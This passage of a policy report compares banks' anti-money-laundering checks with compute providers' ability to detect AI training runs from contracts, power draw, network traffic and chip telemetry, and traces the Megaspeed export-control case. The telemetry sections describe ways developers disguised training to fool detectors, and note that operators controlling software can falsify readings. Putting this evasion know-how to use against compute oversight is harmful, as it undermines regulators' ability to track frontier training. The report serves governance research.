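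Little of this required sophisticated software. Fifty-three of the customers were Danish limited partnerships that shared seven addresses in Copenhagen. A reviewer looking at one partnership might have found nothing odd about its address, but sorting the whole customer list by address would have shown the problem immediately.

### Researchers posing as customers

Danske is one case, and it is well known because it went so badly. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman studied ordinary practice through experiments in which they posed as customers.

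Findley, Nielson and Sharman began with the firms that set up companies for other people. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013) describes how they posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially and approached 1,264 of these firms in 182 countries. Across the full project, they used 21 invented identities to send 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. They varied the wording at random so they could tell which details made firms more careful.

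In *Global Shell Games*, the report on the whole project, 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reported that mentioning international law made no significant difference. Firms became more cautious if the customer looked like a front for terrorist financing or if the email mentioned the American tax authority. BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds* adds that hints of corruption or a bribe made firms somewhat more willing to bend the rules. Firms seem to have worried more about a named authority known for pursuing people than about the existence of a rule.

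For the second experiment, the researchers formed real shell companies and used them to ask for accounts at all of the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. Under international standards, banks should scrutinize the riskier ones more closely. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* little or no difference between risky and harmless companies in how often banks replied, how often they offered an account or how well they identified the owners.

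The banks did not seem to be chasing profit. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the researchers claimed revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million for their companies, and that the larger sums made no real difference to how banks responded. When a company's email suggested secrecy or terrorism, banks tended to accept or refuse the company outright instead of checking its background. Findley and colleagues think staff may be following a routine out of habit, whatever the email says.

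Both experiments measured how banks responded by email. A bank that answers a dubious enquiry politely could still reject the customer after seeing the paperwork, so the results probably overstate how easily the shell companies would have got accounts. They provide less evidence about how well banks monitor accounts once they are open. The results still matter for correspondent banking because a correspondent bank in New York relies on the respondent bank to tell risky customers from harmless ones, and the typical bank in this experiment made little effort to do so.

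### Reports filed and money seized

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that receives them. In 2017, 19 large American banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. The median bank saw law enforcement follow up on 4% of its reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators in Europe investigated roughly 10% of reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

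The Bank Policy Institute represents banks that would like to file fewer reports. "Follow-up" means that somebody contacted the bank, but an investigator can read a report, or find it in a database search years later, without doing so. Still, the low percentages fit with banks' incentives, since regulators rarely complain about unnecessary reports.

Estimates of how much criminal money the system recovers are lower still. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized and froze less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds for the years 2010 to 2014.

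It is reasonable to conclude from these figures that authorities recover a small part of criminal money. The figures don't show how much more criminal money there would be without anti-money-laundering rules, so they can't prove that the rules don't work, although people often cite them as proof. Authorities know roughly what they have seized, but nobody knows how much criminals earn, so the researchers built their totals from older estimates of drug sales, fraud and other markets, which vary enormously. The economist Peter Reuter has questioned whether estimates of total laundering are feasible or useful at all. The percentages also leave out crimes deterred because moving the money was too difficult, and they include seizures that had nothing to do with a bank's report.

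### Records that helped later

Banks have a better record of helping investigators who already know what they are looking for. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The reports include large cash transactions as well as suspicious ones. An investigator with a suspect's name can search them for accounts, business partners and dates that the bank's analysts had no reason to connect.

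The Danske investigation worked the same way. Journalists had named 21 companies at the centre of the Russian Laundromat scheme, which allowed the investigators to search for those names in payment records the branch already held. They found 177 customers who had received money from those companies through two banks in Moldova and Latvia. A similar search for a scheme in Azerbaijan found 75 customers.

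The correspondents' files also helped prosecutors. Danske's false answers had kept its dollar accounts open, and they became the basis of the criminal case. According to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty*, the bank misled its American correspondents to keep accounts and, in one case, to open one. Prosecutors could show this because JPMorgan's staff had taken notes on what they heard in Tallinn in 2008 and the third bank had kept its questionnaires.

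This kind of use depends on how long each party keeps its records. Estonian law required the branch to keep customer documents for at least five years. Bruun & Hjejle's team had ten years of data, including 87 million payments, and could trace money that had left the branch before JPMorgan's first visit.

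## What a compute provider can see of a training run

A correspondent bank works mostly from messages written by other banks. A compute provider can also measure the electricity its machines draw and the data they exchange while a customer uses them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how much can be learned from such measurements. The measurements are good evidence that somebody is training a model, at least under test conditions, but much weaker evidence of who is training it and almost no evidence of what the model is for.

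### Contract and payment

A provider normally has a customer's name, billing address and payment details, as well as the IP address, time zone and device language of whoever logs in. Heim and colleagues found that large and small providers already collect all this, and warned that a customer can fake much of it.

The contract and payment records are the only ones that identify anyone. The provider has to link whatever it measures later to a name in the contract, so if that name is false, it will attribute the measurements to the wrong customer. The contract also gives the size of the order, but its only evidence of training is the purpose the customer stated. Payments don't show whether the customer is training a model, because a chip usually costs the same per hour whatever it computes.

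In the Norwegian example, the American company's contract names the Dublin firm. The developer's logins might have been a clue, but the Dublin firm issues the passwords and may route the connections through its own systems.

### Number of chips and hours

Customers cannot easily falsify how many chips they rent or for how long, because the provider supplies the chips and bills for them. The maximum FLOP calculated from a lease is therefore a reliable upper limit on any training run on those chips, but the customer could have used them for many small runs or for inference instead.

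A customer's order gives some indication of what the chips are for. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s in 54 days, and the Norwegian block is almost exactly that size. A provider can reasonably guess that a customer who wants this many chips on one fast network is planning a large training run, but a company might place the same order to run a popular chatbot.

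The same arithmetic shows how large a training run fits under the remote access rule, which applies above 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives its TPP of 15,832. Suppose that a customer right at the threshold trains a model for 90 days at 40% of peak speed:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- 758 × 9.895×10^14 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.776×10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3×10^24 FLOP
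- 10^26 ÷ (2.3×10^24) ≈ 43

The run would use about 2.3% of 10^26 FLOP. At this rate, the customer would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, performs about 2.25×10^15 of these operations a second and has a TPP of 36,000. It takes only 334 of them to exceed the threshold, but in 90 days they would do the same 2.3×10^24 FLOP. TPP measures speed, so the rule allows roughly the same amount of computation whichever chips the customer rents. But with 8-bit numbers, both chips can do twice as many operations a second for the same TPP, which doubles the total to about 4.7×10^24.

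The threshold is therefore low compared with frontier training, but this helps only if someone adds up each customer's use. Five rentals of this size would together supply more than 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 43 would supply 10^26. If subsidiaries of one company held these rentals, each bill would look modest.

A provider can easily add up the compute used across its own sites. Adding up compute across accounts requires knowing which customers have the same owner, which technical measurements cannot show. The provider cannot count compute that a customer rents elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that would calculate each customer's cumulative FLOP from allocation logs, bills and usage records, and concludes that providers would probably need to share information for the audits to work.

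### Power draw

A landlord who cannot log in to the servers can still roughly estimate the size of a cluster from its electricity use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training. At that rate, 758 chips would draw about 0.8 megawatts and the Norwegian block about 17 megawatts, excluding cooling.

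Heim and colleagues point out that the EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance. A site with 758 H100s would have to report, but nobody could tell from a yearly figure what the equipment was used for.

Power is a poor measure of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, considered an operator who declares some work to an inspector and secretly does more. If the inspector has only a power meter, energy sets this limit:

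hidden operations ≤ (most energy the declared work could use − least it could use + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ least energy per hidden operation

The range is wide because an operation's energy use depends on the length and values of the numbers and on the chip's voltage, none of which a meter records. Tests on Nvidia's A100 chip gave a worst case in which the hidden work could be 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at the declared number length. (It can exceed 1 because chips process shorter numbers faster.) The worst case requires every unknown to take the value that best suits the operator, which may be impossible in practice, but a schedule that the researchers considered achievable still hid 0.41 of that capacity. With much more information, including a rerun of the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059.

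A provider that rents out its own chips can already use its billing records to set a tighter upper limit on a customer's computation than the amount of power used would give. The pattern of power use is therefore more useful to the provider than the amount.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady industrial load, with thousands of chips running near their rated power for days or months, whereas the power used for inference varies with demand. Within a large training run, though, the chips draw more power while they process a batch of data and less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with it.

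*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In tests on simulated five-minute recordings, in which either a training run or inference made up 90% of a data centre's AI load, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of the recordings that had no large run. A simpler method that looked for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs when the rhythm held steady but only 23% when it wandered moderately. The detector needs only two power readings a second.

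There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false alarm rate per period would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. Banks have had problems when analysts had to clear that many. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number by combining a whole day's recordings and aiming for one false alarm per thousand innocent days. They still caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment, a developer using that disguise needed 93% more compute to get an equally good model.

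These results are promising, but they come from simulated data, because measurements of whole data centres are proprietary. The researchers also had to write their own model of how inference uses power, and had no real recordings to check it against. Measurements from a real data centre could be noisier. The detector recognises only a regular cycle, and some ordinary jobs, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, have the same kind of cycle.

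The best measurements on real hardware are from a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models they had not used to build it. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw has a distinctive pattern when it updates the model's weights.

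The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. The classifier recognised nearly all the training disguised in three of these ways, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It recognised the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the estimate, until the researchers added a rule aimed at it. A provider would not put a probe on each of 16,000 chips, but it could perhaps check a sample.

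### Traffic between machines

Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, while chips working for different customers don't need to communicate. The switches that carry this traffic can record which machines exchanged data, when and how much, without recording the data itself.

Jiang and colleagues, who work at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used such records to find faults on a large training platform. The platform's engineers know which machines each tenant rents, but not how many jobs the tenant runs or which machines each job uses. Their system correctly identified 19 separate jobs on 2,880 chips from one minute of traffic. It also inferred how the developers had divided the model and the data among the chips in five jobs of 1,024 chips each. In another test, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

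This fills a gap in the billing records, which cannot distinguish one large run from many small ones. But every job on the test cluster was a training job, so the results don't show how well the system would tell training from inference. Internet traffic may help separate the two. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet while it is under way, whereas a chatbot continually sends answers to its users.

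Internal traffic could also expose a false account of who is using the chips. If the Dublin firm says it serves several hundred small companies but all 16,000 chips are working as one group, its account is probably false. Chips working in many small groups would be much weaker evidence that the account is true, since one developer can run hundreds of small experiments.

### Inside the machines

AI chips record how busy they are, how much memory is in use, how hot they are and how much data moves in and out. Reading these measurements doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work. More detailed tools exist, but one of them makes a job take more than ten times as long, so no provider could leave it running.

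Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. It did about as well on a type of chip that the researchers had left out when building it, so a provider might not have to rebuild the classifier for each new generation of chips.

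The method works partly because training a model on a piece of text takes more computation than running the model on it. To run the model, a chip makes one pass through the model's calculations. To train it, the chip must then work backwards through those calculations to determine how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training and improved the classifier meant to detect it. In the last round, the person disguising the training could study the classifier's inner workings, and accuracy against unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. When several chips worked together, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of training, even when it was disguised. This is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight.

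An earlier classifier distinguished kinds of AI model on a university cluster with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also pointed out that researchers usually generate the test workloads themselves, so these workloads are more uniform than the ones paying customers run.

None of these measurements includes the customer's code, training data or weights, which contain nearly all the evidence of what the model is for. Providers generally design their services so that their own staff cannot see these, and most customers would refuse to rent chips otherwise. A provider that could read the training data might discover that a customer was building a model from research on pathogens, but someone would still have to test the finished model to learn what it could do.

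Confidential computing could eventually offer a compromise. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area in which a customer can run code and prove a fact about it without revealing the rest. A customer might prove that it had used a certain dataset or run a certain safety test. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this for commercial use. The method also depends on the customer's cooperation, so a provider would have to make the proof a condition of the lease, and the Dublin firm would have to pass that condition on to the developer.

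### Whole machines, bare space and lessees

How much of this a provider can use depends on what it rents out:

| Evidence | Provider's software runs the jobs | Customer rents whole machines | Customer rents space and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and type of chips | Exact | Exact | What the customer declares or staff notice |
| Hours used | For each job | Length of the rental | Length of the lease |
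| Power draw | Each machine | Usually each machine or rack | Each room or incoming cable |
| Traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, if the provider runs the network | At most, traffic that leaves the building |
| Counters in the chips | Yes | Only through software the customer controls | No |
| Code and data | Only with permission | Only with permission | No |

A provider that rents out whole machines can no longer trust the counters, if it can read them at all, because the customer controls the operating system and can make it report any readings they like. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, and say that chips would need special protections to guarantee this against an operator who controls the software. Kimpson and colleagues say that such protections do not yet exist. The provider can still rely on the power and traffic records, because they come from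 equipment it owns.

A landlord who rents out bare space can see much less. The landlord can still read the power meter, which is all the detector for the once-a-second rhythm needs, but may not know which chips are drawing the power. Without that, power draw is a poor guide to the number of chips. One rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. That is as much as about 25 of the H100 servers.

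A provider can take the same measurements when a lessee is between it and the developer. The American company could know within a day that one very large training run had begun on the Norwegian chips, but it would still need the Dublin firm to tell it who the developer was.

The studies measured whether a chip was training. None of them tried to identify the person or company using it, and better sensors would not solve that problem.

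### Training that is harder to recognise

Most of these methods assume that a run takes place in one building, on chips that constantly exchange data. Developers have been learning to train with much less communication, mainly so that they can use chips in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

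Each provider in such an arrangement has only part of the run. It can still measure its own chips and would probably notice that they were training something, but it would record a smaller run than the real one and could miss the sparse communication between sites. The paper suggests that providers could look at how much data a group of chips sends out and to which addresses, but that this would be difficult unless they shared information with each other. It is uncertain how likely anyone is to train this way to avoid a threshold. Frontier developers still have good reason to keep most of a run together, since slow connections leave expensive chips idle.

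The other change is that developers now do more of the work outside the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as fine-tuning and longer computation during inference become more powerful. A provider could identify the main run but miss the later work that made the model dangerous.

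Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest case for the classifiers because it includes long stretches of inference. All the training runs Gargiulo and Kulp recorded were ordinary fine-tuning, and the undisguised runs in Rahman and Tajdari's study were mostly conventional training too. Nobody has published a comparable test on a large reinforcement learning run, so the 97% or 98% accuracy may not carry over.

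### Developers that own their data centres

Outside providers could measure most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training, because both companies rent nearly all of their chips. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, do much of their training in their parent companies' data centres, with no outside provider. The same is probably true of several large Chinese developers, since Heim and colleagues list ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the biggest owners of data centres.

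Companies that train models on their own hardware have better records of a training run than any outside compute provider, including the code, but nobody independent reads them. If Google trained a model above a reporting threshold and didn't report it, the people who could tell from the power draw would all work for Google. Renting compute doesn't guarantee independence either, because some of the largest providers have close partnerships with the developers they serve.

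Governments could cover this gap by placing the duty on whoever operates a large cluster, whether or not they have customers. The power meter is more useful here than for a provider checking its own tenants, because an inspector can attach one to the incoming cable and read it without relying on the owner's software. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for such an inspector.

The gap matters less for indirect customers. A developer hides behind a reseller because it has no adequate data centre of its own or cannot legally buy the chips for one. But a scheme that covered only rented chips would be a weak check on frontier training as a whole, even if providers did their part well.

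### Few customers, but little sign of purpose

Compared with a correspondent bank, a provider has few large customers to check, and it can measure again tomorrow if today's result is unclear.

Even when a provider can tell that a customer is training a model, it is hard to know what to conclude about the customer, because training is a normal use of AI chips. A bank's software, by contrast, looks for payments that don't fit the customer's business, and many of those it flags are at least odd. In the earlier example, five of 1,000 large customers were fronts for somebody else. If 300 of the 1,000 train models, including all five fronts, a perfect training detector would flag 295 ordinary developers along with the five fronts, or one front in every 60 customers flagged.

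A detector is more useful when the provider can compare its results with what the customer declared. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers verify the identity of customers who want the largest configurations, ask them to declare what they will run, check the declaration automatically, and follow up on any mismatch. Banks similarly ask a respondent how much money it expects to move, then watch for payments that don't fit. The 295 ordinary developers would declare that they were training models, and the measurements would match their declarations.

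Suppose that the Dublin firm declares that its customers will use the Norwegian chips for inference. A week later, all 16,000 are exchanging data as a single group, and their power draw is rising and falling once a second. The American company has good reason to think that the declaration is false, early enough to act. It can ask the Dublin firm who is using the chips, but if the firm lies again, the company can't identify the user with its own instruments.

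## The Megaspeed case

The closest real counterpart to the Dublin firm is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, installed them in rented data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing power. One of its largest customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible breaches of export law, and added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List in November 2026. Megaspeed and Alibaba deny wrongdoing. No charges or court filings were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

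### From Nvidia to Alibaba

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's total Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion up to 2025. It cites press reports that no other company in Southeast Asia imported more.

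The chain had at least five links:

1. Nvidia supplied chips to companies that build servers.
2. One of those companies, Aivres Systems in California, sold servers to Speedmatrix. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023.
3. Megaspeed and Speedmatrix rented space and power from landlords, including Bridge Data Centres and DayOne, which had borrowed heavily from banks.
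4. Apex signed contracts with Megaspeed for the computing power.
5. Somebody used the chips. It could have been Alibaba's own engineers or Alibaba's customers, and their names are not public.

Apex was an indirect customer of Nvidia and the landlords, in the same position as the importer's local bank relative to the New York bank. Anyone who rented through Apex would have been one step further away.

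Most of what is known about the contracts comes from internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters reviewed. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 totaling $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. That total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters reported earlier that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in the region.

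Some of Megaspeed's purchases closely match Apex's orders. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), also from Reuters, lists an $804 million order that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres in July 2025 for 249 units with Nvidia's GB300 chips. It also lists a $1.1 billion agreement to supply Apex with another 44,820 petaflops by the end of February 2026, where a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. That is exactly the combined rated speed of 249 racks of 72 GB300 chips, at 180 petaflops per rack for 16-bit numbers. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered the same number of servers with H200 chips.

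Megaspeed therefore seems to have bought at least some machines to fill Alibaba's orders. The figures don't prove that the machines were delivered. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of the deals may have needed.

If the 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity did arrive, it would be about 60 times the threshold in the remote access rule. Running at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 65 days. A single contract with an indirect customer would have supplied enough compute for a frontier training run, although there is no public evidence of what anybody trained.

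### What the government has established

The main official account is a joint statement dated 16 November 2026. In it, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave these dates:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring of sensitive chips turned up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
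- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive.
- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Singapore's police confirmed, in an email quoted by the news site Newsio, that they are separately investigating suspected breaches of local law.

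On 23 November 2026 Commerce filed a rule that put seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex, on the Entity List. Commerce will by default refuse applications for licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason given, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Commerce acted on this risk without saying that a diversion had occurred, much as a bank can close an account without proving that the customer laundered money.

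Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

### Smuggling or renting

Press coverage of Megaspeed often mixes two suspicions with very different legal consequences. One is that somebody physically moved chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. The other is that Chinese companies used chips in Malaysia and elsewhere over the internet.

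The public evidence of smuggling is suggestive but incomplete. According to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres. Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republished these statements, adds that what Nvidia told Washington about the data centres differed from Megaspeed's own account. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed had described a large cluster in an unnamed "specific area".

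The missing chips could have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, so they are not necessarily in China. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, US senator Cotton (2025) cited a New York Times investigation which reported that US officials had found some export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips might have been awaiting installation or shipment elsewhere. The internal documents that Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China.

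The evidence of renting is much stronger, at least between Megaspeed and Apex. Their contracts were for computing power in overseas data centres, and several ran for years. Reuters did not find out whether anyone in China had logged in.

Renting was probably lawful at the time. Under the 2023 export rules, Apex would have needed a licence to buy the machines in Singapore because it had a Chinese parent, but those rules did not cover most remote rental. The remote access rule changed that only four days before Commerce filed the listing.

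The arrangement could still have broken the law. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, shipments to Megaspeed needed licences regardless of who used the chips. A supplier that knew of a Chinese customer's military purpose could also have needed a licence under the May 2025 guidance.

The third possibility is that Megaspeed was in effect buying the machines on Alibaba's behalf, which the 2023 rules were partly meant to prevent. Apex paid large deposits in advance, and Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security. A customer who finances the hardware, has a claim on it and uses it for years looks a lot like a buyer. But large customers of ordinary cloud companies also pay in advance, and a customer who has paid a $2 billion deposit would want some security for it. No court has decided which description fits.

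### What Nvidia could have known

Nvidia could have seen that Megaspeed was an unusual customer without inspecting a data centre. The company was founded in 2023 and accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales the following year, according to Cotton. It was spun off from a Chinese company and bought most of its chips from the American branch of another Chinese company. The New York Times found only two employees in Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday. None of this is illegal, and new cloud companies often grow quickly with few staff, but a bank would normally want an explanation before it handled billions of dollars for such a customer.

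The timing of the orders was another possible warning. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. (The Trump administration scrapped the system.) But an honest buyer would also hurry to order before a permit requirement, which weakens this evidence.

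Nvidia knew by late 2024 that chips in the region might have been diverted. It asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to audit their Southeast Asian customers and verify that those customers still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). This is fairly close to a correspondent bank's request for information, because Nvidia asked its own customers to check on theirs. But such an audit can only show whether the servers are still there, so a data centre could pass even if every login came from China.

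Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the government asked for its sales records. Speedmatrix's $804 million order for GB300s from Aivres is dated July. If Aivres filled the order, Megaspeed received Nvidia's newest chips through an intermediary after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. In late 2026, well over a year after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

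Nvidia said its policy was to follow export restrictions, including the government's lists of sanctioned companies and prohibited end users. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List until November 2026, so for most of this period a check against the list would not have found it. Aivres was a different company from Inspur, but its ties to Inspur gave Nvidia good reason to look more closely at whom it supplied.

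### The landlords and their banks

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, was the first landlord known to act. It removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, about four months after the New York Times made the investigation public.

DayOne acted nine months after Bridge. Bloomberg reported on 3 December 2026 that DayOne was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the listing, according to *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Coglianese, 2026, *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*).

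A landlord in DayOne's position could have known its tenant's name, how much power it used and what the newspapers were reporting about it. It might not have been surprised by a Chinese customer behind Speedmatrix. DayOne had once been the international affiliate of a Chinese data-centre operator, and Chinese technology companies had driven much of the demand in the region. Until November 2026, supplying them from Malaysia was mostly legal.

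Eighteen megawatts is slightly more than the Norwegian block would draw, and could power roughly 17,000 H100s. DayOne reportedly told its banks that it would end the relationship within 90 days. In that time, 17,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. A developer with a dangerous training run under way on that much hardware might therefore be able to finish it before being evicted, though there is no sign that Speedmatrix's customers were doing anything of the kind.

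The landlords' banks had more influence than they seem to have used. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a fuller copy of the Bloomberg report, says that American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian facility tightened the wording of their loan documents after Megaspeed's removal, to limit their own legal risk if a tenant broke US law. Bridge had good reason to keep its lenders happy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, it was trying to raise about $6 billion for Thailand and increase its Malaysian loans to at least $5 billion.

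DayOne's lenders apparently did not treat Speedmatrix as an obstacle until the listing. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks agreed in October 2026 to lend DayOne another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The investigation had been public for a year by then. It is not known whether the banks asked about Speedmatrix. A month later, DayOne's plan to sell shares in the United States was on hold, and Bloomberg's sources said the company would have to remove every link to Megaspeed before investors would reconsider it.

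A landlord can protect itself financially without asking who is using the chips. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with another Malaysian landlord, YTL, for 96 megawatts over seven years. The terms required a $300 million bank guarantee to protect YTL if Megaspeed did not pay. The American banks in the 2001 Senate inquiry had also worried mainly about being repaid.

Commerce opened its investigation before any of these companies is known to have acted. Nvidia acted in June 2025, Bridge and its lenders in 2026, and DayOne only after the Entity List left it little choice. Some may have had private doubts earlier, but they kept doing business.

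### Which bank check would have helped?

Bankers would have had four obvious questions for Megaspeed. The most useful would probably have been where its money came from.

| Check | What it could have turned up | Earliest likely date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Megaspeed's origins in a Chinese company | 2023 | Its owners were still unclear in 2026 |
| Source of funds | Speedmatrix's pledge of equipment to Apex | June 2024 | Taking Alibaba's money was not in itself illegal |
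| Named end users | Apex as a customer | Late 2024 | Apex might have had customers of its own |
| Right to ask | Whether the chips were still there, and who logged in | After delivery | Megaspeed could give a false answer |

A young company with a nearly empty office was buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so someone else was presumably paying for at least part of it. On 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, which could claim it if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found the agreement in corporate records, and Malaysian records showed it was still active on 11 November 2026. Apex's registered address was in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada.

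A supplier that searched those records in the summer of 2024 could probably have found the connection to Alibaba almost a year before Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. The search would have been about as difficult as looking up the British companies whose payments passed through Danske's Estonian branch. Short-sellers seem to have been the first to draw public attention to the connection. Culper Research, which stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The pledge confirms that the two companies were financially linked, but it does not establish the amount or that Alibaba's money paid for the chips.

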